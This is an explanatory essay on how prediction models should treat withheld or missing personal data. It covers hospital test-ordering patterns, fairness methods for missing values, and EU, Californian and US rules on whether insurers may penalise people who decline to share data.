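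Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay longer than three days. Adding age group and race reduced the overall error rate by 0.26 points on 13,337 test patients, but raised it by 2.16 points for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. They found that any test of whether every group gained at least 0.2 points would have a worst-case chance of error above 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They conclude that the hospital would probably keep the base model. When the model instead predicted the length of stay in days, all four groups gained accuracy and there were enough data for a test.

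A participatory system tests each answer separately, so it doesn't have to show that every group gains at once. But the tests still rely on data from small groups, and the system keeps the questions that looked most useful on the validation data. If the hospital uses the same data to estimate the gains it displays, the estimates will tend to be too high.

Patients might also care about more than accuracy. Cornelis and colleagues prove that extra personal information can make a model's explanations worse even when its predictions stay the same. For example, if a chest X-ray already identifies pneumonia perfectly, adding a white blood cell count may split the explanation between the two and make it less clear which one matters. A display that shows only the gain in accuracy would not show this loss of clarity.

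### Group averages and individual patients

Even a well-estimated gain is an average. Suppose that reporting HIV status reduces the number of wrong predictions in a group of 100 from 30 to 20. Reporting may have corrected 10 predictions and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. A patient can't tell from the average which of these happened, or whether their own prediction is likely to get better. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that their similar conditions don't protect individuals. They recommend also telling patients how much their own prediction would change and how well the data represent people like them. *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023) takes a more individual approach and reports that each person may need to release only a small subset of their features to get the same prediction error as with all of them.

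Opting out also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores the withheld feature, because the base features may still reveal it. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that clinical notes can contain traces of a patient's race even after someone has removed direct references to it, and so can medical images. The base model's prediction for a patient who leaves race blank may therefore still partly depend on race.

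### Training data from before anyone could refuse

The hospital in these experiments knows the optional features of everyone in its training data. It can train the base model on all patients and measure the gain for each group, including groups whose members later decline to answer. Protected User Consent also gives non-sharers the base model's prediction, but Leemann and colleagues designed it for training data in which people have already chosen whether to share.

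Participatory systems run into the same problem once patients start using them. In the four-group example, only younger women and older men, all of whom are ill, would report their sex and age. A hospital that retrained its model on these answers would have no records identifying older women or younger men, so it could no longer check whether the questions harmed them. Everyone who left the questions blank would be healthy, so a blank would become informative.

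Joren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest either asking patients to volunteer the information separately for monitoring the model, or giving more weight to groups that rarely answer. The second option requires knowing how common each group is among the new patients, and they regard it as an open problem. Volunteers may also differ from other patients in the same group, so the first option wouldn't fully remove the bias either.

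### Patients who don't want accuracy

Both guarantees assume that everyone prefers more accurate predictions. This is reasonable for most diagnoses, but an error rate counts a missed illness and a false alarm equally, and few patients would consider them equally bad. In the four-group example, the base model misses all 50 ill patients, while the full-feature model gives 24 healthy women a false alarm. Someone who fears a missed diagnosis far more than an unnecessary test might prefer the full-feature model even if it made more errors overall.

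The assumption that people want accurate predictions fails when a prediction determines what they get. Joren and colleagues give the example of predicting organ failure to decide who should receive a transplant. A patient who wants a higher place on the waiting list would prefer an overestimate of their risk. A health insurance customer with a poor fitness score would prefer an underestimate of their costs. The insurer could truthfully tell this customer that sharing the score would make the prediction 10% more accurate, yet the premium could still rise. To make an informed choice, the customer would need to see the price with and without the score.

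## Hospital records and missing data the person did not choose

Patients rarely decide which laboratory tests appear in their hospital records. If a doctor doesn't order a test, the record has a blank where the result would be. The doctor's choice may draw on a physical examination, a conversation and years of experience, none of which the record contains, so a model that ignores the blank can lose useful information. But other patients have no test because they never got to see a doctor, and their blanks don't reflect a doctor's judgment.

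### What an ordered test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well doctors' test-ordering habits predict whether a patient's records show them alive three years later. They examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year, 2005–06. For 233 of the tests (86%), having the test on record at all was significantly associated with survival, even among patients of the same age, sex and race. Whether one of these tests was missing was therefore informative beyond those three base features.

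About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count. Of these, 92.9% survived, compared with about 96.1% of the others (calculated from the study's totals). Older patients have more tests, but after adjusting for age, sex and race, the odds of death were still 45% higher for patients with a count. Doctors tend to order the test when they are worried about a patient, so a blank often means the doctor judged the patient to be well.

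The time of the test reveals even more about the doctor's judgement:

| When the white cell count took place | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous count | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | High | 95.3% |

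Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

Agniel and colleagues then compared the timing and the results of tests as predictors. For patients who had had the same test twice, one model used the hour, the weekday and the interval between the tests, and another used the results. For 174 kinds of test, at least one model predicted better than age, sex and race alone, and timing did better than results for 118 of those (68%). Results still added information, since a model with both did best for 127 kinds. The 68% also depends on knowing the interval. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the result for 106 kinds of test and the hour for 104.

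These models were deliberately simple. Each used one kind of test and left out the patient's diagnoses and drugs, so the timing would probably add less to a fuller model. Agniel and colleagues say that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. But blanks also help more practical models. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) compares several methods for predicting bloodstream infections in patients with a tube in a large vein. Flagging the missing values generally gave more accurate predictions than the other imputation methods.

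### When a missing test is a bad sign

For 22 of the 272 tests in the Boston study, patients with the test on record were more likely to survive. These tests include cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors at the two hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. A patient with no cholesterol test may not go to check-ups. So a missing cholesterol test is linked to a lower chance of survival, even though a missing white cell count in the same database is linked to a higher one.

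Missing tests also seem to be a bad sign among Korean dialysis patients. *Regular laboratory testing and patient survival among patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis* followed 34,950 patients, of whom 5,036 did not have regular laboratory tests. Those patients died at a rate of 85.8 per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 79.0 for the rest. These are crude rates, so differences in age or illness may explain some of the gap. Because dialysis patients are all seriously ill, a missing test is unlikely to mean that a doctor thought the patient was well.

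*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes how such blanks can be more common in some groups than in others. Some patients live far from a hospital or have no insurance. Others don't fit the guidelines, which often come from research on the people thought to be at highest risk, such as men for heart disease and people with lighter skin for skin cancer. A doctor who expects a group to be healthy may also order fewer tests for its members.

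A blank may even mean that the patient had the test somewhere else, since one hospital's records may omit care received at another (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017, *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*). Training only on patients with full records doesn't avoid the problem, because those patients are unusually sick. In a sample of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014, *Hidden in plain sight*) found that those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class.

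### The same blank in two groups

Suppose a hospital wants to predict who will develop kidney disease within a year. It serves 1,000 people in a city and 250 in a rural area, all with the same base features. Everyone in the city sees a doctor, who orders a kidney test for the 200 who look unwell. In the rural area, 50 people see a doctor and have the test, and the other 200 never see a doctor. For simplicity, the model uses only whether a test is on record, not its result or where the person lives.

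| Group | Kidney test | People | Develop the disease | Actual risk | Full-feature model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | On record | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 7.2% |
| City | Blank: the doctor thought them well | 800 | 16 | 2% | 4% | 7.2% |
| Rural | On record | 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Rural | Blank: never saw a doctor | 200 | 24 | 12% | 4% | 7.2% |

The full-feature model pools the 1,000 people with a blank, of whom 40 develop the disease, and predicts a 4% risk for each. The actual risk is 2% for the city residents and 12% for the rural ones. If the hospital offers a check-up to everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, it invites none of the 200 rural residents in this group, who most need to see a doctor.

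The base model's 7.2% is closer to the truth for those 200 people but further from it for the 800 in the city. Ordinary training favors the full-feature model, even for predictions about people with a blank, because its average squared difference from the actual risk across all 1,000 of them is 16 squared percentage points, compared with 26 for the base model. People in the city account for four-fifths of the blanks, so they largely determine what the model learns from a blank.

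The hospital could fix this by recording whether each person has seen a doctor. The model could then predict 2% for one kind of blank and 12% for the other. Adding where people live as an input would also work, though a standard logistic regression would need an extra term for rural residents with a blank.

Neither remedy is enough if the outcome is also missing. Someone who never sees a doctor may never get a diagnosis. If doctors diagnose only 12 of the 24 rural cases, the hospital's data show a 6% risk instead of the actual 12%, and even a model with all the right inputs would learn 6%.

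### Unequal testing in emergency departments

Many medical models have this problem with outcomes, because their developers count untested patients as healthy. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, checked whether Black and White emergency patients have equal chances of being tested. They used visits to a hospital in Boston and another in Michigan, and matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score they received on arrival. These are the rates for 94,320 matched visits in Boston:

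| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture, for infection | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, for heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The Michigan hospital showed a similar pattern. The differences are small, and matching had already narrowed them considerably. Before matching, the gap for a complete blood count in Boston was 9.1 percentage points. The researchers couldn't tell why doctors ordered each test, so the figures don't show which patients had too few or too many.

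A model trained on these records to predict serious infections could still underestimate the risk for Black patients, since fewer blood cultures mean fewer confirmed infections. Chang and colleagues did not measure any model's errors. Doing so would require knowing which untested patients were ill.

### When doctors change what they order

A model that relies on blanks can also fail when doctors change which patients they test. Suppose the city doctors in the kidney example start testing everyone they see. The 800 city residents they would have judged healthy now have a test on record, so the old model predicts a 20% risk for them instead of 4%, although their actual risk is still 2%. All the remaining blanks belong to rural residents with a 12% risk, for whom the model still predicts 4%.

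*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) raises the same possibility for models that predict severe injury after an accident, since a measurement now taken occasionally may become routine. A change in paperwork could have a similar effect. According to *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, nurses who check a patient and find nothing wrong may leave no record, so a blank can be a good sign. If the hospital starts requiring nurses to tick a box after every check, a blank may no longer predict anything.

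*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a model in use that warns intensive-care staff about circulatory failure. The model relies partly on how recently someone ordered a laboratory test, apparently as a sign that the staff are worried. Researchers had anticipated this and, before the model went into use, tested for it by simulating measurements at regular intervals, but they found only a minor effect. The alarms may also change the staff's behaviour. Within four hours of an alarm, the testing rate for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, was 74%, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. A model that treats a new test as a sign of concern could therefore be reacting to its own alarm.

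Developers can also choose the wrong model if the pattern of blanks in their validation data differs from the pattern in later use. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) compared choices made with matching and differing patterns, keeping the proportion of missing data the same. The differing pattern changed which model was chosen in about a third of cases. The new choice was worse in 58.3% of those cases and better in 37.3%, so the mismatch led to a worse choice in roughly a fifth of all cases.

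Retraining the model regularly would help with gradual changes, but *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* advises against updating automatically without first checking whether and how the reasons for the blanks have changed. Retraining the kidney model on new records wouldn't help much if the rural residents' illnesses were still missing from them.

### Fairness on complete records

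A hospital that checks only its complete records can easily miss this kind of unfairness. In the kidney example, the 250 people with a test have a 20% risk wherever they live, and the full-feature model predicts 20% for all of them. The hospital would find no difference between city and rural patients, because all the model's errors are in its predictions for people with no test result.

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, studied how inaccurate such a check can be. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. An analyst wants to know this difference for the whole population but can calculate it only for people with complete records. One remedy is to give those people more weight when complete records are rare among people like them. If one in four similar people has a complete record, each person with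 one counts four times.

They prove a limit on the error of the weighted estimate. One part of it depends on how closely the weighted records resemble the whole population, and it disappears if the weights are exactly right. The other part comes from having a limited sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(log n₀ / n₀)

where n₀ is the number of complete records in the smaller group. A hospital with few complete records from a minority therefore can't measure fairness precisely, however many it has from the majority.

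Zhang and Long tested this on the COMPAS data, with sex as the protected attribute. They deleted values in three ways and compared the estimated gap between men's and women's error rates with the true gap. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in percentage points.

| What the deletions depended on | No weights | True weights | Weights estimated by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
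| Nothing | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Recorded features | 1.52 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| The deleted values themselves | 5.32 | 3.83 | 5.11 |

Estimated weights corrected most of the extra error when recorded features explained the blanks, but very little when the deleted values themselves explained them. The researchers know the true weights only because they made the deletions themselves. Estimated weights can also increase the error. In the second row, weights from another common method, a support vector machine, raised the average mistake to 46.5 points. In a smaller dataset of 649 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, weights from logistic regression made the estimate somewhat worse than using no weights.

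Weighting wouldn't help in the kidney example either. The tested rural residents have the same base features as the untested ones, so they would all get the same weight, and the estimate wouldn't change. To correct it, the hospital would have to examine some of the people who never came in.

Including the incomplete records can also mislead. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* warns that the gap between two groups may look smaller among people with missing data only because favourable outcomes are rarer there. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other among complete records, and 10% and 6% among incomplete ones. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 4, although the second group is still approved only 60% as often as the first.

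### Fair decision trees without imputation

*Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) showed that filling in missing values can itself introduce unfairness. Most methods for training a fair model had been designed for complete data, so the obvious solution was to fill in the blanks before applying one.

First, a filled-in value can be more accurate for one group than for another. Suppose a test result averages 100 in group 1 and 120 in group 0, with the same spread in each, and 80% of the blanks belong to group 1. The single value with the smallest average squared error is 104. That is 4 away from group 1's average and 16 away from group 0's. In general, the two groups' average squared errors differ by

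|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + V₀ − V₁|

where p is each group's share of the blanks, m its average and V its variance. Here this is 0.6 × 20² = 240, and the group with fewer blanks gets the worse substitute.

Second, whoever uses the model may fill blanks differently from whoever trained it, so a model that was fair in training may not be fair in use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) examines how the same mismatch affects the accuracy of clinical models. It distinguishes a model's performance in use from its performance measured on validation data whose blanks were handled differently. Third, Jeong and colleagues prove that no way of filling blanks is right for every type of model. For some data, every filling method that allows one type of model to be both fair and accurate prevents another type from being both.

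Their alternative, Fair MIP Forest, is a set of decision trees that never fills anything in. Like scikit-learn's tree-based classifier, it learns which way to send a blank at each branching point. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups

where a larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Finding the best possible tree is very slow, so the researchers stopped after 60 seconds, trained about 30 trees this way and let them vote.

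The researchers tested the method on COMPAS and the Adult census data, both with artificial blanks, and on a survey of American high-school students with real blanks. On COMPAS, the trees were more accurate than every rival method at the same level of fairness. On the Adult data, they tied with a rival that filled blanks with the average. On the school survey, they were more accurate when the researchers tolerated a larger difference between racial groups, but one rival reduced the difference further, to about one percentage point.

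In the school survey, students from underrepresented minorities were more likely to have nothing recorded about a second caregiver. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of single-parent families. Many of these students presumably had no second caregiver to describe, so the blanks weren't necessarily refusals.

### What imputation can destroy

Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, prove that filling in blanks first can also remove information that a fair model needs. Their proof uses one feature that can be 0, 1 or blank. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill, and all 20 have a blank. Of the 80 healthy patients, 40 have a 0 and 40 have a 1. A model that uses the blanks classifies everyone correctly, so it is equally accurate for every group.

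If the hospital fills the blanks with 1, 60 patients have a 1, but only 20 of them are ill. The model is then most accurate when it calls everyone healthy, which misses all 20 ill patients. Filling the blanks with 0 has the same effect. Either way, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can recover the loss.

A flexible model can usually detect filled-in values, as Le Morvan and colleagues showed for continuous features, but this feature has only two possible values, so filled-in values look exactly like recorded ones. A separate availability indicator would preserve which values were missing.

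Adding indicators is the simplest remedy that Feng and colleagues tested. On COMPAS and census data, it did about as well as filling in the blanks first when the blanks were random or depended on recorded features, and significantly better when they depended on the missing values or the outcome. To make blanks depend on the outcome, the researchers deleted the number of prior offences for 40% of defendants who reoffended and 10% of those who didn't, which made the blank predictive by design, as in Leemann and colleagues' simulations. On the school survey, where the blanks were real, the improvement was marginal with one fairness method and clearer with another.

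An indicator isn't always enough. Feng and colleagues also built a dataset in which a low value of one feature predicts one outcome when a second feature is present and the opposite outcome when the second is missing. In a linear model, an indicator can only raise or lower the overall score, so it can't reverse the first feature's effect. Training separate models for different patterns of blanks gave almost perfect accuracy on this dataset. But each model then has fewer records to train on, and someone may get a worse prediction than another pattern's model would have given them.

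Filling in missing values separately for each demographic group can also do harm. Suppose doctors test most of group A, whose results average 5, but only the sickest members of group B, whose results average 10. If nine in ten results come from group A, the overall average is 5.5. If the untested members of group B would have averaged 4, filling in the overall average is off by 1.5, while filling in group B's own average is off by 6. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the recorded data can't show which method is better, because that depends on why the values are missing. On real intensive-care records, they found that the choice of method affected which groups got worse predictions, and they recommend comparing several.

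### Why a missing test is not a refusal

Leemann and colleagues argue that a model should use a person's decision to withhold data only if that person consents. When a test result is missing because a doctor didn't order the test, the patient hasn't made such a decision, so this argument for ignoring the blank doesn't apply. Patients also have different interests from insurance customers, because a high predicted risk usually gets a patient more attention, while a high predicted cost raises a customer's premium.

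Ignoring the blank can therefore harm the patients this approach is supposed to protect. In the kidney example, Protected User Consent would give the 200 rural residents the base model's prediction of 7.2%. This is better than the 4% they get from a model that groups them with healthy city residents, but still far below their actual risk of 12%. A dialysis clinic whose model ignored missed tests could lose a warning about patients who are more likely to die.

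Some blanks in hospital records are refusals, though. A patient may decline an HIV test, and Agniel and colleagues note that patients' preferences can influence whether a doctor orders an optional screening test. Others go without a test because they can't afford it. A hospital could separate these cases by recording a reason with each blank, such as "not needed", "declined", "could not pay" or "no visit". Its model could then use the blanks that reflect a doctor's judgement and ignore those that reflect a patient's refusal, and staff could contact the patients who never came in.

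The case for using these blanks also depends on who uses them. Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could include testing patterns in their models of life expectancy and healthcare costs. A blood test at 4 am that helps a hospital notice a sick patient could then raise that patient's premium, even though the patient chose neither the test nor its timing.

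## Privacy and insurance law: may a refusal be held against someone?

Whether an insurer may charge someone more for leaving a field blank depends on where the person lives and what kind of policy they are buying. In the earlier example of 100 customers with the same base features, those who shared a fitness score cost $2,000 each, those who didn't cost $6,000 each, and the base price was $4,000. Suppose a new applicant with the same base features declines the fitness app, and the insurer's full-feature model predicts a cost of $6,000. The main rules would apply like this:

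| Rules | Charging the applicant $6,000 for declining | Charging the applicant $4,000 and giving sharers a discount |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Probably unlawful, but untested | Probably lawful |
| California's privacy act | Unclear, because declining an app may not count as using a privacy right | Lawful if the discount reflects the value of the data |
| US rules for individual health policies | Unlawful | Unlawful if the discount reduces the premium |
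| US rules for employers' health plans | Lawful within limits, as part of a wellness programme | Lawful within the same limits |

### Consent and detriment in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires every organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of the six it allows. Consent must be freely given, and Article 7(4) requires anyone judging this to take "utmost account" of whether a company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Recital 43, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, presumes that consent obtained under such a condition isn't free. Under Recital 42, consent also isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

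An insurer that priced policies from a customer's state and plan before it had an app can hardly argue that an ordinary policy needs the app's data, so it would struggle to defend making every applicant install the app. It also couldn't argue that applicants are free to go to a rival. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, rejects that argument in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* because a person's freedom to choose would then depend on what other companies offer.

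The same guidelines give two examples that help show whether a higher price is a detriment. In the first, a bank asks customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. If refusing could lead to a higher fee, consent may not be freely given. In the second, a fashion retailer sends general discounts to everyone on its mailing list, and personalised ones to customers who let it study their shopping habits. A customer who withdraws consent gets the general discounts again. The EDPB doesn't regard this as a detriment because the customer lost only a "permissible incentive".

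The bank's customer pays more than the ordinary fee, while the retailer's customer returns to the ordinary offer. By this reasoning, the insurer may give people who share their data a discount from $4,000, but may not raise the applicant's price above $4,000. The guidelines require the company to show that consent was free despite an incentive. They don't explain how to tell a genuine ordinary price from one the company has quietly raised, the same difficulty as with discounts for monitored drivers.

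The consent rules only indirectly protect an applicant who declines the app, because that applicant has given no consent to invalidate. If declining is costly, the consent of those who shared their data becomes invalid, and the insurer would probably have to delete their fitness scores. This is a strong deterrent, but it doesn't entitle the applicant who declined to a price of $4,000.

### "Consent or pay"

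Some websites let users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying a fee. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice wrote that users who refuse must be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". So charging users who refuse isn't always unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) concludes that, in most cases, large platforms can't get valid consent under the GDPR if users can only accept behavioural advertising or pay a fee. The EDPB recommends also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data, and it says companies should consider whether any fee is appropriate before deciding how much to charge. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its version of this choice in April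 2025, but it did so under the Digital Markets Act, which covers only the largest platforms.

The opinion covers only large platforms and personalised advertising, so it doesn't settle the insurance case. An insurer could argue that its extra $2,000 is more defensible than a website's fee because it covers the expected claims of people who decline. But the EDPB's consent guidelines list "substantial extra costs" as an example of pressure that prevents consent from being freely given, and $2,000 is half the base price. The base price also resembles the free alternative that the EDPB recommends, since it lets the applicant buy the same policy without providing the data or paying the extra $2,000.

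A recent Norwegian decision concerns discounts more directly. On June 1, 2026, Norway's regulator fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp 20 million kroner over a loyalty club with more than six million members, according to PPC Land's *Elkjop hit with NOK 20M GDPR fine over loyalty club consent failures* (2026). CyberInsider's *Norway fines largest electronics retailer $2.1M for client data violations* reports that members had to accept newsletters, profiling and analytics together, and that the company promised discounts without properly explaining the profiling. These objections concern how Elkjøp asked for consent, so an insurer could meet them by asking separately for each use of the fitness data and explaining it.

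### Is the prediction the applicant's personal data?

The rules on what the insurer may do with the refusal itself protect the applicant more directly. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A prediction of $6,000 that an insurer attaches to a named applicant and uses to set their premium very probably meets this test. Some doubt remains because the same court held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the immigration applicant's personal data.

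If the prediction is personal data, the applicant can ask to see it. If the decision is fully automated, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data, and that providing a formula isn't enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. For this applicant, a useful answer would be that the price would have been $4,000 if the insurer had ignored the blank.

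An applicant's right to object to the prediction depends on the insurer's legal basis for making it. If the insurer relies on its legitimate interests, the applicant can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the insurer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The right doesn't apply if the insurer can show that the prediction is necessary for the insurance contract.

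The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted in final form on November 10, 2026, set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful and real, the company must have no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. Accurate pricing is a plausible interest. The base model is less intrusive but also less accurate in this example, so the insurer would argue that it isn't equally effective. The applicant's best argument is probably about the third condition, which takes account of what people reasonably expect. Few people who read that an app is optional would expect the insurer to treat their answer as evidence about their health.

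Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So an insurer can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by buying its predictions from another company or having an employee approve them without much thought. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), even the content a platform recommends could count as a decision if the consequences are serious. A 50% higher premium would be a stronger case. An insurer may still automate decisions necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then demand that a person review the result.

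The applicant's case would be much stronger if the prediction counted as health data. Companies need explicit consent to use health data unless another specific exception applies, and a legitimate commercial interest isn't one. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data are sensitive if someone can deduce a protected trait from them, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though customers might be buying them for somebody else. Refusing to install an app is weaker evidence of a sensitive trait than a partner's name or a pharmacy order, but a court might still decide that an insurer that treats the refusal as a sign of poor health is using health data without consent. Otherwise the applicant would have less protection because the insurer's guess was poor.

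The legislation may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including one that would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing rules apply until those negotiations finish.

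### A German clause that treated silence as unhealthy behaviour

A German insurer wrote an adverse inference into its disability policy. The policy rewarded exercise and medical check-ups by placing customers in one of four classes. With everything else unchanged, a year in the lowest class could raise the premium by 2%, and a year in the highest could lower it by 1.25%. If the insurer didn't receive the information in time, for example because the customer had left the programme or objected to the transfer of data, it treated the customer as not having behaved healthily. If that meant the lowest class, five such years would raise the premium by about 10%, unless the contract capped the increase.

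A consumer association sued, and the courts struck out the clause. The appeal court's judgment, OLG München's *Unwirksamkeit von Überschuss- und Übermittlungsklausel in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2022), rests on German law against unfair contract terms. In such a case, judges must consider the reading worst for customers. On that reading, customers bore the whole risk of missing data, even when the insurer or its sister company had lost the data. Gyms also sent in data, so a healthy customer's record could end up blank in many ways.

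The court also struck out a clause that linked the premium to healthy behaviour without explaining how. It held that customers must be able to judge, when they sign, whether the programme is worthwhile. Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed on June 12, 2024, that both clauses were invalid, as reported in *Streit um Fitness-Tarif*. But Universität Münster's *Telematiktarife in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2024) points out that that court didn't declare fitness-based policies unlawful in general.

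The Munich judgment doesn't decide whether an insurer may penalise a deliberate refusal. An insurer could redraft the clause so that it applies only to customers who object to sharing their data and explains the effect on the premium. That would remove the unfairness the court identified, but the clause would still treat refusal as evidence of unhealthy behaviour, and the insurer would have to defend that treatment under the GDPR.

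### California's ban on retaliation

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data a business holds about them, and to stop the business from selling it. Section 1798.125, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), forbids a business to discriminate against someone for using these rights. The ban covers refusing service, offering lower quality and charging a different price, including through discounts. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) dates the section's latest amendment to November 2020.

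This broad exception lets a business charge different prices if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data to the business. But the state regulation in Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices* bars a business from offering a price difference if it can't make a good-faith estimate of that value.

Someone who installs the fitness app and later has the data deleted has clearly used a right under the act. It is much less clear that someone who never installs the app has used one, because the act gives no general right to withhold data from a business. A dispute about loyalty programmes raises the same issue. California's attorney general takes the view that the benefits of all such programmes should reflect the value of the data. The law firm BCLP's *Does the CCPA require that the benefits conferred by a loyalty program* argues that this conflicts with the statute,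 which applies the value test only when a business treats people differently for using their rights. If BCLP is right, the ban doesn't help the applicant in the example.

Even where the test applies, the value of someone's data differs from what their refusal predicts. If sharers sent a random number instead of a fitness score, as in the earlier variation, the number would be worth nothing, but sending it would still predict a lower cost. An insurer that charged customers more for deleting their numbers would be charging them for refusing, which the wording of the exception doesn't obviously allow.

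The act also has large gaps for insurers because it exempts medical information that federal health-privacy law covers and much of what federal financial-privacy law covers. Stricter federal rules govern health insurers' premiums in any case.

### American health insurance and wellness programmes

Leemann and colleagues write that the United States permits only five factors to affect a health premium: location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependants. This is true of new policies that individuals and small employers buy under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Adults' premiums may differ by a factor of at most 3 for age and 1.5 for tobacco use.

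For an individual policy, the insurer therefore can't charge the applicant more for refusing to install the app. If the price for their age, area and plan is $4,000, they pay $4,000 either way. The insurer can't give sharers a discount, because the premium would then depend on a factor that isn't on the list. It could perhaps reward them in some other way, such as with a gift card, if state law allowed it.

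The list doesn't apply to life, disability or car insurance, or to large employers' health plans. An insurer can charge a large employer more because its staff had expensive claims the year before. But federal rules forbid any employer's plan from charging one employee more than a similar colleague because of their health, except through a wellness programme.

The rules for a wellness programme depend on what employees must do to earn the reward. If they only have to share their fitness data, the programme counts as participatory. It must be open to all similar employees, but these rules don't limit the reward. If employees have to walk 8,000 steps a day, the reward generally can't exceed 30% of the cost of covering one employee, or $2,700 if that cover costs $9,000 a year. The employer must also offer an alternative to people who can't safely walk that far. Avoiding a surcharge counts as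 a reward, so the same rules apply whether an employer gives a discount to employees who take part or adds a surcharge for those who decline.

As a result, employees who decline to share data may have less protection under these rules than those who share it and miss a target. The Americans with Disabilities Act gives them some protection by requiring that participation be voluntary if a programme asks about disabilities or includes a medical examination. In 2016 the federal agency responsible for the act decided that a programme could offer incentives of up to 30% and still be voluntary. A court found in 2017 that the agency hadn't justified that figure, and the limit lapsed in 2019. The agency proposed a much lower limit in January 2021 but soon withdrew it.

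It is unclear how much a refusal can cost an employee before taking part in a wellness programme stops being voluntary. Yale University charged some employees $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, for opting out of its programme. Yale settled a class action about the charge in 2022, so the court never ruled on whether the amount was too high.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Most of the rights above let people see or contest a prediction after a company has made it. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law pays too little attention to which predictions companies may make. They proposed a new right covering inferences that affect important decisions, are hard to verify, and either are invasive or could damage someone's reputation. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis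 for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

The $64,000 prediction in the five-customer example would fail on reliability because it came from one person's medical bills. A prediction based on thousands of past non-sharers could pass, but the insurer would still have to explain why a decision to keep fitness data private is an acceptable basis for a health premium. Leemann and colleagues cite the proposal in support of their own rule, but they consider the lack of consent decisive. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test is more flexible, so a hospital could use a missing blood test to identify patients at risk even if an insurer couldn't use the same blank to raise a premium. But the test is still a proposal, and it relies on regulators and courts to decide what is acceptable,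 which they could easily disagree about.

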